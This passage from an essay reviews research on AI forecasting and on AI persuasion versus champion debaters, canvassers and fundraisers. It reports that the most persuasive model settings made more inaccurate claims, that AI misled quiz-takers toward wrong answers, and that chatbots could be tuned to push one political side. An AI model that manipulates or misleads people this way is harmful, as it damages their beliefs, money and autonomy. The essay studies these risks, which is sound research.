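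Forecasts of AI progress have more room for improvement. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' seven famous Millennium Problems that year. By September, OpenAI's model had resolved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. One such miss could be chance, but according to Alexander, forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and chance alone would have produced some overestimates too.

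More contests could show whether bots and professionals share a ceiling or bots can surpass the professionals. If the bots' score against the professionals stays near zero for several years while models keep improving at other things, a shared ceiling becomes the better explanation. If it rises above zero and keeps rising, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong. To detect a lead of two points, Metaculus would need to pool the results of roughly four to ten contests like those of 2026, which would take between one and three years. Some of the professionals should also forecast without AI. Otherwise, people who rely on the newest models will improve along with the bots, and the score will stay near zero even if the bots are far better than unaided people.

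Researchers could learn more quickly by varying the information forecasters have, for example by giving a strong and a weak model the same fixed set of documents about each question. If the strong model did no better, the documents would probably be what limited accuracy. If both models then improved when they received more documents, the extra information would have raised the limit on accuracy, as it does in weather forecasting.

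The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a test in which researchers can measure the true chance of an outcome. Alexander explains that it uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, because researchers can replay a saved game repeatedly. If one side wins 620 of 1,000 replays, its chance of winning from that position is about 62 percent. The irreducible error for anyone who knows only the position is then 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, and any error beyond that comes from the forecaster. Researchers could also change one thing in the saved game, such as a treaty, and see how much it alters the result. If people and AI systems forecast from the same positions, the results would show how far each is from the ceiling in a simulated world. Researchers can't replay a real election, so they can't check its chances in this way.

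## Persuading people

Persuasion is Narayanan and Kapoor's other example of a task that people already do about as well as possible. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. AI models have since beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations, so skilled people were clearly below the limit in those tasks. But few experiments have asked listeners to do anything strongly against their own interest.

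### What researchers measure

Most experiments measure a change in stated opinion. People rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader and then rate it again. A control group talks about something unrelated. If the first group ends up at 62 on average and the control group at 50, the persuader's effect is 12 points. Other experiments measure an action, such as signing a petition or giving money.

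Nobody has derived a ceiling for either measure, because that would require predicting how a real listener responds to every possible argument. Economists have calculated one for an idealised listener, in a theory called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose a buyer thinks a used car has a 30 percent chance of being sound, and will buy it if the chance is at least 50 percent. The seller can choose the type of inspection but must report the result honestly. With a perfectly accurate inspection, the car sells 30 percent of the time. The seller does better with a lenient one that passes every sound car and three in seven of the others. Out of 100 such cars, 30 sound and 30 unsound ones pass, so a car that passes has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and the buyer buys 60 percent of the time. No inspection can lead to more sales, because at least half of the cars sold must be sound and only 30 are.

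Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to test and train models. The best models persuaded consistently, and training by trial and error made even small ones significantly better. But real listeners sometimes believe lies or distrust honest reports, so the limit on persuading them could be above or below the theoretical limit.

### Early signs of a ceiling

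Early evidence suggested that persuasion was close to its limit. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared political messages written by 24 language models and found that the largest were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which leaves little to gain once a model does both. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of early research, describes a study in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants.

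*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, models did better than people by a fiftieth of the typical spread in people's responses (g = 0.02), which is indistinguishable from zero. However, the results varied much more than chance would explain. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, most used GPT-3 or GPT-4, and the search for studies ended in May 2025.

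*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), the largest study of persuasion in conversation, found that talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The study had 76,977 British participants and covered 707 political issues. Larger models also did better in conversation, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, so if the 2024 results did reveal a ceiling, it applied only to single messages. Later stages of training could matter more than size, since two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points.

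### AI against champion debaters

The strongest evidence that AI can surpass skilled persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The researchers published their plans in advance, randomly matched each listener with a person or an AI model, and did not tell listeners which they had. In the three experiments on opinions, the conversations were about ten British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes.

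The researchers gave people a good chance to beat the AI. To find talented amateurs, they ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 online workers. They also recruited 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research. Every group except the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their results compared with the AI's.

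| Persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

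(The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment. The same method puts AI's lead before coaching at 6.0 points.)

For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's view. It also showed them what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance.

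No individual matched the AI either. The best person's estimated effect was 9.9 points, while the AI's average in the first two experiments was 13.9. So the ceiling for this kind of conversation is at least 40 percent above the best human performance the researchers found. The method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were above the AI's by a nominally significant margin, but chance alone would produce about 16.

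The human persuaders included no politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople, and all of them were strangers to their listeners. A friend or a family doctor might do much better.

### Skill or speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tested an AI that had to write messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. These limits reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, and its average difference from the coached debaters was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

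This suggests that the AI was no better than the best people at choosing what to say, and that it won by saying more. The experiment changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more. But practice is unlikely to close the gap, because even skilled people choose their words at only about 10 bits a second.

The researchers think the extra words worked because they contained more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across all the groups of people and models, those that made more claims changed opinions more. Slowing the AI also took about 12 points out of 100 off listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell about half as much.

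The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The reported gain from coaching implies that the coached debaters made only four or five claims in a conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. They may have chosen better facts or used them better.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. On immigration, conversations with AI raised the share of people supporting a policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video of up to a minute. In the *Science* study, telling models to use facts and evidence had made them 27 percent more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. But Chen and colleagues found no overall gain from the same kind of instruction, which helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Conversations with more sources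 and numbers were no more persuasive than others.

These findings count against the idea that facts always persuade better than other material. They are weaker evidence against the importance of quantity, because the models typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation under every instruction, while listeners wrote 68. The test with the slowed AI is still the best one of cause and effect, and it gives clearer evidence of an advantage from writing more text than of one from using facts.

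Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that human slowness matters in few real-world tasks, but it seems to matter a lot in text conversations. They could reply that their prediction allowed people to use simple tools. The experiment blocked copying and pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for an answer. A canvasser with a folder of prepared paragraphs might have closed much of the gap.

#### How much faster could persuasion get?

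An AI that already answers in under a second gains nothing by writing faster, so the next limit may be how fast people read. The AI wrote 294 words a message, or about 1,900 words in a typical conversation. At 238 words a minute, a person would need eight minutes to read that, more than half of a 14-minute conversation. Someone who spent all 14 minutes reading could get through only about 3,300 words, 1.7 times as many as the AI wrote.

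Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If that pattern continued, filling the whole 14 minutes with reading would add only about two points. This is a rough estimate, since nobody recorded how fast the listeners read or whether they read everything. A model could also put more into each sentence, find better arguments or keep the conversation going longer.

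The AI's advantage would probably shrink if the debates were spoken. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, counting the time they spent thinking, but people can comfortably speak at 160. An AI could not talk much faster than that and still be easy to follow. It might still recall more relevant facts than a person, so only an experiment with spoken conversations can show how much of its lead would remain.

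A more basic limit is whether people will listen at all. Researchers paid people to take part in all these experiments. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation, and it moved each of them by 14 points, the electorate's average opinion would move by only 0.14 points. However, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that wanted its model to favour one side would already have an audience.

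### More persuasive and less accurate

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims by the models and rated 81 percent of them accurate. The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate claims. When the researchers told a recent version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

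The false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An honest model might therefore be just as persuasive if its developers could get it to make as many claims without making more errors.

In the contest with debaters, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied, so developers have little reason to make their systems more accurate. Using personal information about the listener, which many people fear AI will do, added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average in the *Science* study.

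### Petitions and donations

Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily make them act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to give their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

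The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight approaches to getting signatures. It added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the approaches. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign therefore needs different conversations to get supporters to act and to win over opponents.

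In the last of the four contest experiments, AI competed with 18 canvassers from a fundraising company that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group (1.5 to 11.6), and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0), more than three times as much.

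Nobody tested a slowed AI in this experiment, so it isn't clear that speed explains the result. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, which may work better than giving general facts about an issue. The petition results are a reason not to assume that whatever wins arguments also raises money.

### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 percent of the change in people's opinions remained a month after their conversations. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned 2,782 people from the contest's opinion experiments, five to ten months after they had talked. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. When people from the donation experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers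 had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

An effect of two points could still decide a close vote, and if the conversation happens the day before the election, the effect needs to last only one day. Repeated conversations might also make the effect last longer, though no long experiment has tested this.

Opposing arguments may also limit persuasion. In all these experiments one persuader had the listener's full attention, while voters usually hear from both sides. If two equally persuasive AI systems argued opposite cases, their effects might largely cancel out. Hearing good arguments against a claim might also make a listener harder to persuade. Neither the contest nor the *Science* study tested this, so nobody knows how much of a 14-point effect would remain after a good reply. A simple experiment would have each listener talk to an AI and then to a debater on the other side, with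 the order reversed for half of them.

People can also become more resistant on their own. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders argue for right or wrong answers in a ten-question quiz. At first, quiz-takers followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than they followed people's, but the rate at which they followed Claude's fell by about a point with each question. Quiz-takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its later advice less often. People can learn to distrust an AI in this way only if they know enough to notice when it is wrong.

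### Acting against one's own interest

None of this settles whether Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they objected to earlier tests in which people lost nothing by being persuaded, or at most gave a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, so such tests are weak evidence of whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The same objection applies to a £1 donation, and even more to an opinion about housing or to signing a petition one already supports.

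The quiz comes closer, because participants earned money for correct answers and lost it when a persuader misled them. People working alone got 70 percent right. This fell to 62 percent when human persuaders argued for the wrong answer, and to 55 percent when Claude did. Liu and colleagues found that AI reduced people's earnings by about twice as much as the human persuaders did. But the prediction is about trained persuaders, and these were online workers. The stakes were also small, and the quiz-takers never knowingly chose to lose money. That last point matters only if the prediction requires people to know they are acting against their interest. Most people would say that fraud victims act against their interest when they hand over their savings, even though they do it because of false beliefs.

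*AI is not normal technology* says the prediction is already proving false. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in debates when it had personal information about them, as well as reports of suicides after long conversations with chatbots. The debates were about opinions, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to them too. The deaths are far more serious, but even if the chatbots helped cause them, they don't show that AI is more persuasive than a trained person, because human fraudsters and cult leaders have also led people to ruin or death.

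*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who discussed health, money or public policy with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model could change what people believed and did, but the researchers kept the possible harm low because it would be unethical to test manipulation that caused real harm. They compared the model with printed-style information cards, so their results don't show whether a skilled person would have done better. A model that used manipulative tactics more often was not consistently more successful, so counting such tactics is a poor way to estimate the danger.

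The prediction is also vague about how much allowance to make for people's limited patience, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Patience may be AI's greatest advantage. A fraudster can spend months winning the trust of a few victims, while an AI system could do so with thousands at once. If its success rate were no higher than a skilled fraudster's, the prediction might still count as correct, even though far more people would lose their savings.

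Researchers could learn more without harming anyone by building on the fake scams that many companies already send to their own staff. If the staff gave general consent in advance, an AI and a professional security tester could each spend several weeks trying to persuade employees to reveal a password or approve a false payment. The company would block any false payments and reset any revealed passwords. Employees would have good reason to refuse, so the experiment would test the prediction much more directly than another survey of opinions.
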